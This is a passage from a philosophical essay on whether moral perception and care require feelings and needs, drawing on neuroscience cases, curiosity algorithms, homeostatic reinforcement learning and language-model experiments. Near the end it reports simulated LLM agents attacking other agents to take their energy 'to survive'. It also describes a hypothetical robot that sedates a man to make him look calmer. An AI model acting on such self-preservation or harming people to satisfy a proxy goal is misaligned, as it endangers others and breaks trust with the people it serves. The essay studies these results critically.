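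Toribio Mateas (2024), in *Seeing Wrongness*, argues that most of Vance and Werner's evidence is better explained by thinking than by perceiving. This is a serious objection to a theory of perception, but it matters less to what noticing requires. If Joan's understanding of heavy bags directs her attention to the woman before she reasons about anything, she has still noticed that something matters.

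Another experiment that Vance and Werner describe is a little closer to real life than one using words like "victim". Anderson, Siegel and colleagues (2011) showed people photographs of faces with neutral expressions, each with a caption describing something the person had supposedly done, such as throwing a chair at a classmate, helping an old lady across the street or passing a man on the street. The researchers then removed the captions and showed a different picture to each eye, which makes people see the two pictures in turn rather than blended together. People saw the faces of those who had supposedly behaved badly for longer.

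The researchers didn't separate immoral acts from merely unpleasant ones, although many of the acts were plainly immoral. None of the people in the photographs had harmed the viewers, yet reading a sentence about a stranger was enough to change what the viewers saw, so people can learn second-hand whom to watch. This fits the idea that a perceiver can borrow sensitivity from others, though these viewers had feelings to connect with what they read.

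Neither experiment shows that attention changes what people do. Teoh and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does, using decisions about money. Two partners had $50 each by default, and one of them could accept or reject a different split, such as $70 for herself and $30 for the other. She had either 1.5 seconds or 10 seconds to decide. With 1.5 seconds, her generosity depended strongly on which of the two amounts she looked at first. With 10 seconds, the order made no difference. In some rounds the researchers randomly chose which amount she had to look at first, and this also affected her generosity. The explanation therefore can't just be that generous people look first at the other person's share. This is good evidence for Vance and Werner's claim that attention affects what people decide, but it doesn't show what directs attention when no experimenter does.

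Self-interest sometimes misdirects attention. Hochman and colleagues asked volunteers which side of a screen had more dots. In some rounds the volunteers earned money for being right, but in others they earned it for choosing a particular side, which gave them a reason to cheat. In those rounds they looked less at the places where dots were missing, although these would have shown them the right answer. Vance and Werner add that people in such studies often don't seem to realise they are cheating.

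Guilt may also distort attention. In thought experiments about sacrificing one person to save others, people tend to look at that person before they decide and avoid looking afterwards. Vance and Werner suggest that looking away spares them some discomfort. So even if feeling guides attention, it sometimes guides it away from what matters. Someone with nothing to gain and nothing to feel guilty about would at least not be tempted to look away for those reasons.

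### A woman who missed fear in faces

A rare genetic disease destroyed both amygdalae of a woman whom researchers call S.M. The amygdalae help the brain respond to threats, among other things. Live snakes and haunted houses don't frighten S.M. She also had trouble recognising fear in photographs of faces, although she understood the word and knew when people were likely to be afraid. It looked as though a person had to be able to feel fear to see it in others.

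In 2005, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found a different explanation. They showed S.M. and ten other people small parts of faces, about 3,000 times each, and asked whether the face was afraid or happy. The others relied on the eyes, which are wide open in a typical picture of fear. S.M. didn't, and she rarely looked at the eyes when she viewed whole faces freely. *Psychopathic traits are associated with reduced attention to the eyes* recounts that her recognition of fear became normal once the researchers told her to look at the eyes.

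In Vance and Werner's terms, S.M. had Accuracy without Saliency, like the imaginary software that can classify a pained face only when somebody points it at the face. Her case counts against the claim that people need normal fear to recognise fear in others, and suggests that feeling normally guides attention.

But the amygdala does more than produce fear, so the damage may have disrupted her attention directly. S.M. did use the eyes when asked to tell men from women. She also feels some fear. Breathing air high in carbon dioxide terrified her, and she has avoided medical treatment because it had hurt before. *Impaired fixation to eyes following amygdala damage arises from abnormal bottom-up attention* (2011) reports that S.M.'s first glance at a face was the least likely to go to the eyes, and that her later glances were closer to normal. This is roughly what one would expect if the damage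 had impaired the monitoring that Hutton places before emotion.

A 14-year-old known as SF has the same disease. *Attentional bias towards and away from fearful faces* compares SF with ten healthy volunteers. SF was less prone to fear than they were and worse at identifying fearful expressions. Even so, a fearful face shown for a tenth of a second could draw SF's attention to its place on the screen. The volunteers' attention responded later, and they then had trouble shifting it away from the face. SF didn't have this trouble. So a frightened face can attract the attention of someone who has little fear and can't reliably tell what the face expresses. This suggests that feeling may do more to hold attention than to attract it, although a study of one patient can't establish that.

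The timing of the damage also seems to matter. According to *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice*, people who suffer it later in life recognise fearful faces normally, whereas S.M. suffered it very early. One suggestion is that people need the amygdala to learn about such emotions but not to use that knowledge afterwards. This would support the view that feeling matters mainly for learning. Someone who grew up watching frightened people's eyes may keep doing so out of habit after the damage.

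Yet S.M. can't have relied on normal fear for everything she knew about other people's fear. Once she was told where to look, she recognised fear in faces as well as most people do, so she must already have known what wide eyes meant, or been able to work it out quickly. She had also seen that a neighbour was afraid during a thunderstorm. She might still have learned these things faster if she had felt fear normally.

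All this evidence concerns recognising emotions, which is only part of moral perception, since a torturer also needs to recognise fear. S.M. had to say whether a face showed fear, not whether somebody ought to help.

### Judging a pain one has never felt

Pain is more central to morality, and a few people are born unable to feel it. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared how these patients and a control group judge other people's pain. The two groups' ratings did not differ when painful situations were described in words, and the patients were about as ready to see pain in people's faces. But when they watched video clips of painful events in which nobody grimaced or cried out, the patients rated the pain lower than the control group did, disagreed more in their ratings, and found the clips less upsetting.

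So a person can know that something hurts, and sympathise, without a normal experience of pain. This supports Semler's view that a third-person concept of pain is enough for knowing one's obligations. But a person who relies on such a concept can miss pain that nobody expresses, as these patients can, though to a much lesser degree than the care robot that listened for groans.

Emotional empathy seems to have helped some of the patients recognize pain. Those with more of it saw more pain, both in faces and in the silent clips, while the control group showed no such connection. People who have felt the pain of shutting a hand in a door presumably don't need much sympathy to know what it is like, but these patients have to understand it some other way. The link doesn't prove that empathy made them see more pain, since patients who had learned more about pain might have become more empathetic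 as a result. Still, it is some evidence that feeling guides perception and that one feeling can partly substitute for another.

The patients' own experience may even have misled them. If they used themselves as a model for other people, as Russell says people do, they would have expected other people's injuries not to hurt much. A being with no body would have no such experience to rely on, so it would avoid this mistake but also miss the benefits.

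In 2009 Danziger and two colleagues reported brain scans of such patients. According to *Walking a fine line*, seeing someone else in pain activated the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex in both patients and controls. These regions are also active when people are in pain themselves, which could mean that the patients were sharing a pain they had never had. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* mentions that the regions may instead respond to anything that stands out as important. The more empathic patients also had more activity in regions that people use to take someone else's point of view. According to The Psychologist, Danziger suggested that they took the other person's point of view to make up for being unable to simulate the pain in their own bodies.

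In the hypnosis experiment, by contrast, researchers temporarily reduced people's own sensitivity to pain, and their brains then responded less to pain in others. So the capacity to feel pain probably contributes to most people's response, even if someone who has never had it can develop a substitute. But a weaker brain response doesn't necessarily mean worse judgement. A surgeon may respond less than a passer-by to the sight of a wound and know much better how serious it is.

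More pain doesn't reliably bring more sympathy, either. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* compares healthy people with people who have complete spinal cord injuries at chest level. The injured people scored lower on questionnaires about taking others' point of view and feeling concern for them. The researchers concluded that chronic pain makes people less inclined to respond helpfully, though it is hard to separate the effect of the pain from the effect of losing sensation in much of the body.

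Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low down behind the forehead, may not offer a cleaner test, although Damasio and others have linked the region to emotion and value, and activity there rose with empathy in Danziger's patients. *Walking a fine line* also cites studies of brain injuries as further evidence that affective and cognitive empathy depend on different regions, so an injury could presumably weaken one and spare the other. But the ventromedial prefrontal cortex has dense connections with the amygdala, and it may help the brain to process emotional sights at a very early stage. If a patient with damage there judged a moral case strangely, she might have felt less about what she saw, or she might have taken in less of it to begin with, and only the first would show that moral judgement depends on feeling.

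### What psychopaths overlook

Montemayor compared a machine without feelings to a psychopath, who in his view reads people well but has no remorse. Psychopaths seem to read people less well than that. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* reviews evidence that they have trouble recognising fear in faces, bodies and voices. It also finds close parallels with people with damaged amygdalae. Both groups show weak bodily signs of fear before something unpleasant happens and are poor at learning which signals predict it. On this account, psychopaths have trouble recognising fear in others partly because they feel so little themselves.

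Other studies link psychopathy to differences in attention. In work that Vance and Werner cite, young people with psychopathic traits looked less at other people's eyes and were worse at recognising emotions. Gehrer and colleagues (2019) found that psychopaths in prison spent less time looking at the eyes and were less likely to look there first, whatever emotion the face expressed. A year later, the researchers found much the same in live conversations. *Psychopathic traits are associated with reduced attention to the eyes* extends the finding to men who aren't offenders.

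These explanations are hard to separate because either problem could cause the other. A child who is rarely afraid may find frightened eyes uninteresting, and a child who rarely looks at eyes will miss many lessons about how his behaviour affects people and may come to feel less about it. The experiment with S.M. suggests a way to tell the explanations apart. If psychopaths told to look at the eyes only got better at naming emotions, attention would explain why they misread people but not why they are indifferent to them. If they also began to mind hurting people, attention would help explain their indifference too.

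The view that caring grows out of vulnerability has difficulty explaining psychopathy. A psychopath can starve, bleed and die like anyone else, so having a lot to lose evidently isn't enough to make someone care about others. Jaeger and colleagues can accept this, since they claim only that nothing matters to a being with nothing at stake. Montemayor can say that psychopaths lack the particular emotional needs that draw other people together. But then those needs have to explain concern for others, and being a fragile creature that must keep itself alive explains much less of it. Vetlesen, who made empathy the condition of moral perception, can explain psychopathy more easily than those who appeal to precariousness.

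### Nobody in these studies lacks needs

S.M. has to eat and sleep, and she fears painful dental treatment. People who can't feel pain can still be hungry or lonely. Psychopaths may want money, and those in prison want to get out. Each case shows at most what happens when a person has little or none of one feeling but keeps most of the others.

Even taken together, these cases therefore don't show that people could do without feeling altogether. People may be able to manage without any one kind of feeling, but not without all of them. S.M. may manage with little fear because she has other feelings to go on, and Danziger's more empathic patients may have judged pain better because their sympathy made up for what they couldn't feel. A being with no feelings couldn't compensate in this way, although it might have something else to rely on, such as a great deal of information about how people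 react.

The studies bear even less on needs. A man who can't feel pain still needs to keep his hand out of the fire. He lacks the warning that pain gives, which probably makes him more vulnerable. Similarly, S.M. needs to avoid dangerous people although she isn't much afraid of them. Researchers can find people who lack a feeling, or dull the feeling for an hour, but they can't find a living person who needs nothing. So these results are consistent with both the view that moral perception depends on needs and the view that it doesn't.

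## Whether a machine can be curious without needs

When researchers tested S.M., they showed her a face and asked whether it was afraid. Outside a laboratory, people have to notice fear without being asked about it. A care robot may bring a woman her pills every morning and never find out that she can't open the packets, because its task is to deliver pills and she is too proud to mention it. A system that only solves the problems people give it may miss moral problems that nobody has pointed out. Finding them requires looking into things without instructions, and curiosity often leads people to do this.

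### Choosing problems

Montemayor complains that AI research has concentrated on solving problems and neglected choosing them. He draws on a 2008 paper by the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley about open-ended search, which looks for novelty instead of progress towards a fixed goal.

This can help a robot in a maze. Suppose the exit is three metres to its east, behind a wall, and the only way round begins by going ten metres west. A robot rewarded for getting closer to the exit will go up to the wall and stay there, but one rewarded for reaching places it hasn't been before will sooner or later try going west. Stanley's broader view, given in Brain Inspired's *BI 086 Ken Stanley*, is that people make big advances by following creativity and intuition in uncertain directions, not by chasing objectives. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) suggest that open-endedness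 could help people discover intelligence and also be a component of AI itself.

Montemayor's model is evolution, which keeps generating new problems as well as solutions. A tree that grows taller solves its own problem of getting light but creates one for the plants in its shade. He thinks intelligent beings know instinctively that some problems are more interesting or fundamental than others. This is partly why we trust a good teacher, who can tell us that we are working on the wrong question.

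But novelty and importance are different. The robot that goes west will also explore every broom cupboard on the way. A system that seeks novelty might notice the woman's unopened packets, but it would give them no priority over an unusual stain on her carpet. Montemayor thinks an agent's needs set its priorities. He also counts finding good problems "to be curious about" as one of an intelligent agent's most fundamental needs, and says no agent can satisfy this need by optimising for a fixed goal.

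### A felt gap or a need

The economist George Loewenstein treated curiosity as the feeling of a gap in one's knowledge. Someone who can name six of the seven dwarfs, for example, is bothered by not being able to name the seventh. Montemayor treats curiosity as a need in its own right, as Maslow did when he extended his hierarchy of needs.

These accounts disagree about particular cases. Someone who can't name the seventh dwarf feels a gap in her knowledge, but she is no worse off if she never fills it. A sailor with scurvy needs to know about vitamin C, but he can't feel that gap if he has never heard of vitamins. Similarly, John on the subway doesn't wonder how the standing woman feels, because it hasn't occurred to him that there is anything to wonder about.

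The accounts also set different conditions for a machine. If curiosity is a felt gap in knowledge, a machine that feels nothing can't have it, though it could still represent that it doesn't know something and try to find out. If curiosity is a need, a machine without needs can't have it, and an engineer who built a curious machine would have given it a need. To make this more than a matter of definition, Montemayor has to show that a machine that never learned anything new would itself be faring badly, and not just failing to do what its owner wanted.

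### How engineers build curiosity

Engineers usually build curiosity as a reward for being surprised. The agent predicts what it will observe after an action, and its reward is the square of its error:

*r* = (*x* − *x̂*)²

Here *x* is what the agent observes and *x̂* is what it predicted. When an observation consists of many numbers, the agent adds up the squared errors. The reward leads the agent to places it can't yet predict. As it learns to predict them, the reward falls and the agent moves on.

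This goes wrong if something stays unpredictable however long the agent studies it. Suppose a robot can explore a corridor or watch a television that shows 0 or 10 at random. Each visit to the corridor halves the robot's prediction error there. Its best prediction for the television is 5, which is always wrong by 5.

| Visit | Corridor: error | Corridor: reward | Television: error | Television: reward |
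|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 64 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 25 |

From the second visit onwards, the television gives the robot a larger reward than the corridor does, so the robot keeps watching it. Engineers call this the noisy-TV problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the prediction-error reward and the first remedy to papers that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. His remedy was to reward decreases in error. In the example, the corridor would give the robot a reward of 4 on the second visit (the fall from 8 to 4), 2 on the third and 1 on the fourth, while the television would always give it 0.

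In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) changed what the agent predicts. They trained a network to work out which action the agent had taken by comparing what it saw before and after. Details that the agent's actions don't affect, such as leaves moving in the wind, don't help with this task. The agent then predicted only the features that the network had learned to use. In the video games *VizDoom* and *Super Mario Bros.*, curiosity helped the agent explore even when the game gave no reward.

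A television with a remote control can defeat this method, because changing the channel is one of the agent's own actions. When Burda and colleagues put one in a maze in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), it drastically slowed the agents' learning, though some eventually learned to reach the maze's reward consistently. Without a television, curiosity alone had taken one agent through more than 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* and led two agents playing *Pong* against each other to keep up rallies. Burda and colleagues also point out that an agent can get stuck in the same way in a world that isn't random, if it learns poorly or sees only part of what is going on.

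*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes exploration in noisy environments as an open problem and proposes a new way to reward learning progress, inspired partly by neuroscience.

None of these agents explores to meet a need. The robot is no worse off if it never enters the corridor. So a machine can seek out new information without having needs or any further use for what it finds. Loewenstein could object that the robot feels no gap in its knowledge, and Montemayor that it matches a curious animal only in its behavior, since engineers chose the reward. Both objections may be right, but neither gives us reason to expect the robot to find less new information.

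### What language models ask

A language model can ask a person what is wrong, which is closer to Weil's question to the neighbour than anything a robot does in a maze. But according to *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), models trained to follow instructions tend to answer straight away and fill any gaps with assumptions.

Most of the questions models ask are not curious by the definition adopted in *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026), which counts a question as curious if it brings out assumptions, alternatives or gaps in knowledge. "Which day would you like to travel?" presumably wouldn't count, but "What makes you think you have to go?" might. Across four sets of conversations, 17–28% of the models' questions were curious in this sense. People tended to give more exploratory replies to these questions, and participants in a study found them especially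 helpful in conversations about advice, creative work and research.

This measures what a question does in a conversation, not why the model asked it. Models may have picked up the style from their training text. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025) compared models with Yahoo! Answers users from many countries. The models showed smaller differences between cultures than people did, and came closest to the way people in Western countries express curiosity. Further training narrowed the gap between models and people by up to half.

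Researchers can also train models to ask for information that a user never mentioned. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) took a recorded attempt at a task, stopped it partway, and had the model propose eight different questions. Continuing the attempt to the end from each question showed how much that question helped. The trained model did better because of what it asked, not how often it asked. On the tasks with the longest chains of missing information, it beat models that relied on prompting alone while asking fewer questions.

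This is progress towards finding what nobody mentioned, but the task still determines what is worth finding. The same is true of the tests in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), which leave out facts that a model needs for its answer and check whether it asks for them and then stops asking. A model could get a perfect score on these tests without ever asking about anything outside its task. When models choose their own goals, they choose differently from people, according to *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), but their choices aren't necessarily worse.

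Finding something is also no use if the agent ignores it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (April 2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted solutions in the surroundings of AI agents built on language models. The agents consistently came across this unexpected and highly relevant information but consistently failed to act on it. Better prompts, different tools and a different allowance for reasoning reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, and training on a narrow range of similar tasks made it worse. The researchers conclude that the agents used their surroundings to fetch what they expected to find, not to revise their plans. Newer models may do better. This failure matters for moral perception because a care robot that noticed the unopened packets but kept delivering pills would be no better than one that never saw them.

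Questions can also make people feel that a machine is paying more attention than it is. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people whose assistant asked clarifying questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking its answers and were more likely to accept its mistakes.

### Seeking information because it is useful

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI could be catastrophic, argue that a machine could investigate the world very well without anything like human curiosity. It could estimate how useful information is likely to be, which decision theorists call its value of information, and seek it when that value outweighs the resources needed to get it. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, they say that people who expect every intelligent machine to be curious have overlooked this alternative to delighting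 in discovery or never learning anything.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that nobody can estimate the value of a discovery in advance. They argue that a machine could learn from past cases which sorts of oddity have tended to be worth investigating. Their example is an odd patch of dirt, where a curious person might dig just to see and find buried treasure. Suppose that one odd patch in 200 hides something worth $500. Digging is then worth $500 ÷ 200 = $2.50 on average, so the machine should dig if it costs $1 but not if it costs $5. The machine can decide this without knowing what is under the patch or enjoying finding out.

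Yudkowsky and Soares think a machine without a feeling of curiosity might investigate better than people do. People's curiosity was long satisfied by the explanation that Thor threw lightning bolts, and students today often find the much more useful mathematical explanation boring. If a machine already investigated whatever was worth investigating, it would have no reason to give itself a feeling of curiosity. They compare this to a person taking a pill that makes her love opening car doors. She already opens them when she wants to get in, and the pill wouldn't make her any better at buying groceries.

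They don't claim every AI will work like this. A system rewarded for exploring early in its training might come to value exploration for its own sake, as people do, though probably not in the same form. Their main claim is only that a system can do the useful work of curiosity without the human emotion. The experiment with eight questions supports a modest version of this claim, since it trained a model to ask better questions by measuring how much each one helped.

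### Looking into someone else's trouble

Usefulness always depends on a goal. Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to book him a train and mentions that he hasn't slept since Tuesday. Asking about this would take a moment of his time, which we can count as a loss of 1. If the assistant's only goal is the booking, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that his answer would improve it by 20, then the expected benefit of asking is only 0.2. The assistant correctly calculates that it shouldn't ask, even though it has detected a gap in its information.

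An agent that sought novelty for its own sake might ask, but not reliably. If its reward is learning progress, it will study a woman in constant pain until it can predict that she will sit at the same window every afternoon. Then its reward falls to zero and it moves on, though she is still in as much pain. An agent rewarded for prediction error may do worse, because it has a reason to provoke people who react unpredictably, much as it would keep changing television channels. Montemayor himself says that too much curiosity can lead to moral harm.

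The assistant's decision changes if its goals include the man's welfare. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that he is in trouble and the assistant could help him, with a benefit of 50. The expected benefit of asking is then 5, which outweighs the downside of asking, so the assistant asks. It can do this without feeling curious or having needs of its own. Even in humans, curiosity isn't enough to produce concern for someone. A nosy neighbour may want to know all about the man's insomnia without caring whether he sleeps. The mother-in-law in Murdoch's example looked again because she wanted to be fair.

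The estimate of one in ten remains difficult. If a kind of suffering is new, or nobody has thought to ask about it, the assistant may put the chance of finding anything close to zero and never look. A person who pokes around for no reason might find it by luck. But the reply about the patch of dirt applies here too. Many people in history suffered unnoticed because nobody asked them, and a machine could learn from these cases to check on those who are seldom asked, even when it has no particular reason to think something is wrong.

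## What happens when artificial agents are given needs

An assistant that counts a man's welfare among its goals can ask about his insomnia without needing anything itself. Some researchers have instead given simulated agents needs to see whether they begin to look after each other. The simulated worlds are tiny, and the agents are far simpler than a language model. But these experiments can test whether an agent that has to keep itself going will also help others, a question that the theory linking vulnerability to care leaves open.

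### Reward as the fall in drive

Many of these experiments use homeostatic reinforcement learning, a theory of how animals learn. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the fact that an animal has a set point for each thing its body regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar. Its drive, *D*, measures how far its internal state is from these set points. The reward for an action is the amount by which the action lowers the drive:

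*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after)

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the reward for a meal, whereas here the reward depends on the eater's state. Suppose an animal is *a* units short of food and *b* units short of water, and its drive is √(*a*⁴ + *b*⁴), one of many formulas the theory allows. A meal supplies 3 units of food.

| Before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
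|---|---|---|---|
| 10 short of food, not thirsty | 100 | 49 | 51 |
| 4 short of food, not thirsty | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| Full, not thirsty | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| 10 short of food, 10 short of water | 141 | 111 | 30 |

A meal is worth more to a hungrier animal, and eating it leaves a full one worse off. It is worth less to a hungry animal that is also very thirsty. So the animal's priorities change with its condition, though nobody has given it a list of them. Montemayor doubted that numerical scores could capture how agents rank their needs, but values that change with the animal's condition come closer than fixed preferences would.

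The theory works only if later rewards count for a little less than earlier ones. Otherwise the total reward would depend only on the animal's first and last states, and an animal that starved for a month before eating its fill would earn as much reward as one that ate every day. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with this discount, the behaviour that earns the most reward also best keeps the animal near its set points.

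The theory also explains why animals act before a need arises. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a cue every day and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the animals got the cue but no alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin gave a simulated agent a similar task, and it learned to do the same.

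None of this shows which machines have needs. By this definition, even a thermostat in a cold room has a drive above zero, though nothing is at stake for it.

### A network that regulates its own learning

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) criticize earlier designers for telling a system to keep an arbitrary quantity within a range and calling that quantity homeostatic. They wanted a quantity that would make a difference to the machine itself, so they used the network's learning rate, which determines how much the network changes after each example. A network with a very low rate can hardly adapt, and one with a very high rate overreacts to each example.

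The network has to recognise handwritten digits. The digits 0 to 4 lower its learning rate, and 5 to 9 raise it. At regular intervals the network can take in the digit it has just seen or refuse it. It decides by testing both learning rates on simulated versions of itself, using recent examples, and adopts the one that gives more accurate answers. Man and colleagues compare it to someone who has to tell coffee from beer and also needs a drink now and then to control how alert she is.

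They then repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that a picture of a 0 might count as a "nine". When the labels stayed the same, the network did slightly worse than an ordinary one with a constant learning rate. When they swapped labels after every 100 digits, the ordinary network ended up little better than guessing, while the network with needs kept learning.

The result shows that a network in a changing world benefits from adjusting its learning rate. It doesn't show that the need made the difference, because another way of adjusting the rate might have worked as well. Man and colleagues argue that standard methods such as Adam, which control how much a network's weights change at each step, suit a changing world badly, but they didn't compare their method with Adam. The network may also be less vulnerable than they suggest. In their published pseudocode, a digit's effect depends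 on the label the network predicts, not the true one. If the network misclassifies a 9 as a 0 and takes it in, its learning rate goes down, as it would for a real 0.

### Sharing food

This network has no other agent to care for. Yoshida and Man (2024) studied helping in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* by adapting an experiment on capuchin monkeys. In the experiment, a mesh separates two monkeys, and the only one that can reach food often shares it with the other. In the simulated version, the agent with the food is the Possessor and the other is the Partner.

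Each agent's energy is either high or low. At every step, high energy has a 0.1 chance of becoming low, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. The Possessor can eat the food, which makes its own energy high, or pass it, which makes the Partner's energy high. The Partner cannot act. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row, the run ends.

Yoshida and Man trained the Possessor under four conditions, with 20 runs of each.

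| Condition | Can the Possessor observe the Partner's energy? | Does the Partner's drive count towards its own? | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | It rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | It rarely passed food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | It passed food often, needed or not |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | It passed food more selectively, when the Partner was low |

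Where the Partner's drive counted, the Possessor's total drive was its own plus half the Partner's:

*D* = *D*(Possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(Partner)

Only these two conditions produced long runs with both agents alive.

Working through one step by hand shows why. Yoshida and Man give each energy state a preferred probability, 0.95 for high and 0.05 for low, and define the drive as the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The drive is therefore about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, a difference of 2.94. Suppose the reward equals the fall in drive, and that the Possessor is well fed while the Partner is hungry.

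If the Possessor eats, its energy stays high and the Partner's stays low, so eating is worth 0. If it passes the food, it has a 0.1 chance of becoming hungry, an average loss of 0.1 × 2.94 = 0.29. Without coupling, passing is therefore worth −0.29, so the Possessor eats. With coupling, it also gains half of the fall in the Partner's drive, or 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47. Passing is then worth 1.47 − 0.29 = 1.18, so the Possessor gives the food away.

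A Possessor that can see the Partner's hunger but isn't coupled to it faces the same −0.29 as one that can't see it, so seeing the hunger gives it no reason to act. Even a coupled Possessor feeds itself first when both agents are hungry, because eating is worth 2.94 and passing only 1.47.

### Carrying food and reading faces

We might not learn much from a world with only two actions, so Yoshida and Man also tried a row of five squares. The Partner is stuck at the left end and the food is at the right. To help, the Possessor has to fetch food, carry it to the Partner without eating it, and hand it over. Energy now falls by 0.003 at each step and rises by 0.1 with each meal. In a third world, an open field, both agents can move about, eat and share. An agent whose energy falls too low can't move until the other feeds it, and accidents occasionally disable an agent without warning. In one run,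 an agent fetched food for its immobile partner, which could then move again.

The pattern was the same in both worlds. Agents helped when the other's drive counted towards their own, and otherwise they didn't.

In the open field, the prospect of needing rescue later gave a selfish agent little reason to help. Each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and the agents discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so a rescue 1,000 steps away would count for less than a ten-thousandth of its value. The published reward also includes no penalty for the end of a run, although a run ended for both agents when either starved. So although the experiments show that an agent can have needs, and even depend on a partner, without learning to help, they don't refute the idea that long dependence on others could teach an agent to look after them.

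In these versions the simulation gave the Possessor the Partner's energy level, or added the Partner's drive directly. Animals have to infer each other's states from faces and behaviour. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, therefore gave both agents an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on their energy in a fixed but complicated way. The Possessor could learn to estimate energy from expression by comparing its own expression and energy. It then estimated the Partner's energy in the same way.

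The Possessor learned to help again, but only if its estimate of the Partner's drive counted towards its own drive. In the row of five squares, runs with cognitive empathy alone lasted about 350 steps, roughly as long as a Partner starting at its set point would survive without food. Runs with affective empathy averaged 2,147 steps, and those with full empathy averaged more than 2,600. The Possessor helped to some extent even when the researchers didn't train its ability to read expressions, and they can't yet explain why.

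The method works because both agents turn energy into expressions in the same way. A robot with a low battery doesn't look like a tired person, so a robot that used itself as a guide to people would often be wrong. Similarly, people who have never felt pain may underestimate it in others. A more capable agent might also treat the expression instead of the need. The Possessor could change the Partner's expression only by feeding it, but a household robot with the goal of making a man look less distressed might sedate him without giving him what he needs.

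### Neither enough nor shown to be necessary

Every Possessor in these experiments had needs, but only the coupled ones helped. Yoshida and Man conclude that helping requires a motive beyond an agent's own homeostasis, and they had to add that motive themselves.

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, a revised version of their paper on embodiment, Christov-Moore and colleagues treat the result as support for their theory, since the coupled agent's self has in effect expanded to include its partner. But they hoped to explain how such an expansion comes about, and here a programmer built it in. They also cite a simulation in which an agent sought the widest possible range of future actions and states. It gave up some of its own freedom so that a "pet" could move around more, although it had no explicit goal of helping. This is closer to the kind of expansion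 they hoped to explain, but the agent did it when its representation of the world included the pet's states, so it may have been protecting a range of possibilities that already included the pet's.

The experiments don't show that needs are necessary for helping, either, because no condition rewarded the Possessor for the Partner's state while giving it no needs of its own. By the same calculation, such an agent would gain 1.47 by feeding a hungry Partner and lose nothing. It should help more readily than the agents Yoshida and Man trained, though someone who thinks only vulnerable beings can care would still deny that it cared.

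### Survival and pain in language models

Language models sometimes behave as if they had a drive like the Possessor's, though nobody deliberately gives them one. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents run by eight models in a simulated world of 30 by 30 squares. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gains 50 from food, and dies if it runs out. The instructions included these rules and a list of possible actions, such as sharing energy and killing other agents to take theirs, but no goal of survival. The agents looked for food anyway, and when it was plentiful they often reproduced and shared energy.

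In a harsher test, two agents had 20 units of energy each and there was no food. Agents run by GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and one said before attacking, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." Agents run by Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared their energy in 83.3% of trials. Agents run by GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared.

GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% when one added sentence told the agents that they were players in a simulation game. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the original attacks may therefore have reflected a genuine survival instinct. The result seems to me to point the other way. The agents had just as little energy in both versions and would die just as soon, so their behaviour depended on the description rather than their condition. A starving animal would stay hungry however its situation was described. The sample also seems to have been very small,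 since all the percentages are multiples of one sixth. That suggests six trials per model, so the attacks may have fallen from five to one.

In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure. GPT-4o's agents always complied when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when they had to cross lethal poison. Agents run by GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always crossed the poison, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents had killed for energy in half of the earlier trials. An agent with a real need to stay alive would presumably rank survival more consistently. Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. That could also explain the inconsistency, since people write about both desperate survivors and soldiers who follow orders into danger.

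*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) adapts a test from animal research. If an animal puts up with more cold for tastier food, but only up to a point, it seems to be weighing the two against each other, which is some evidence that it feels pleasure and pain. Keeling and colleagues asked nine models to choose 1, 2 or 3, with each choice scoring that many points. They told the models that choosing 3 would also cause a moment of pain, and varied its stated intensity from 1 to 10, with 50 runs at each level.

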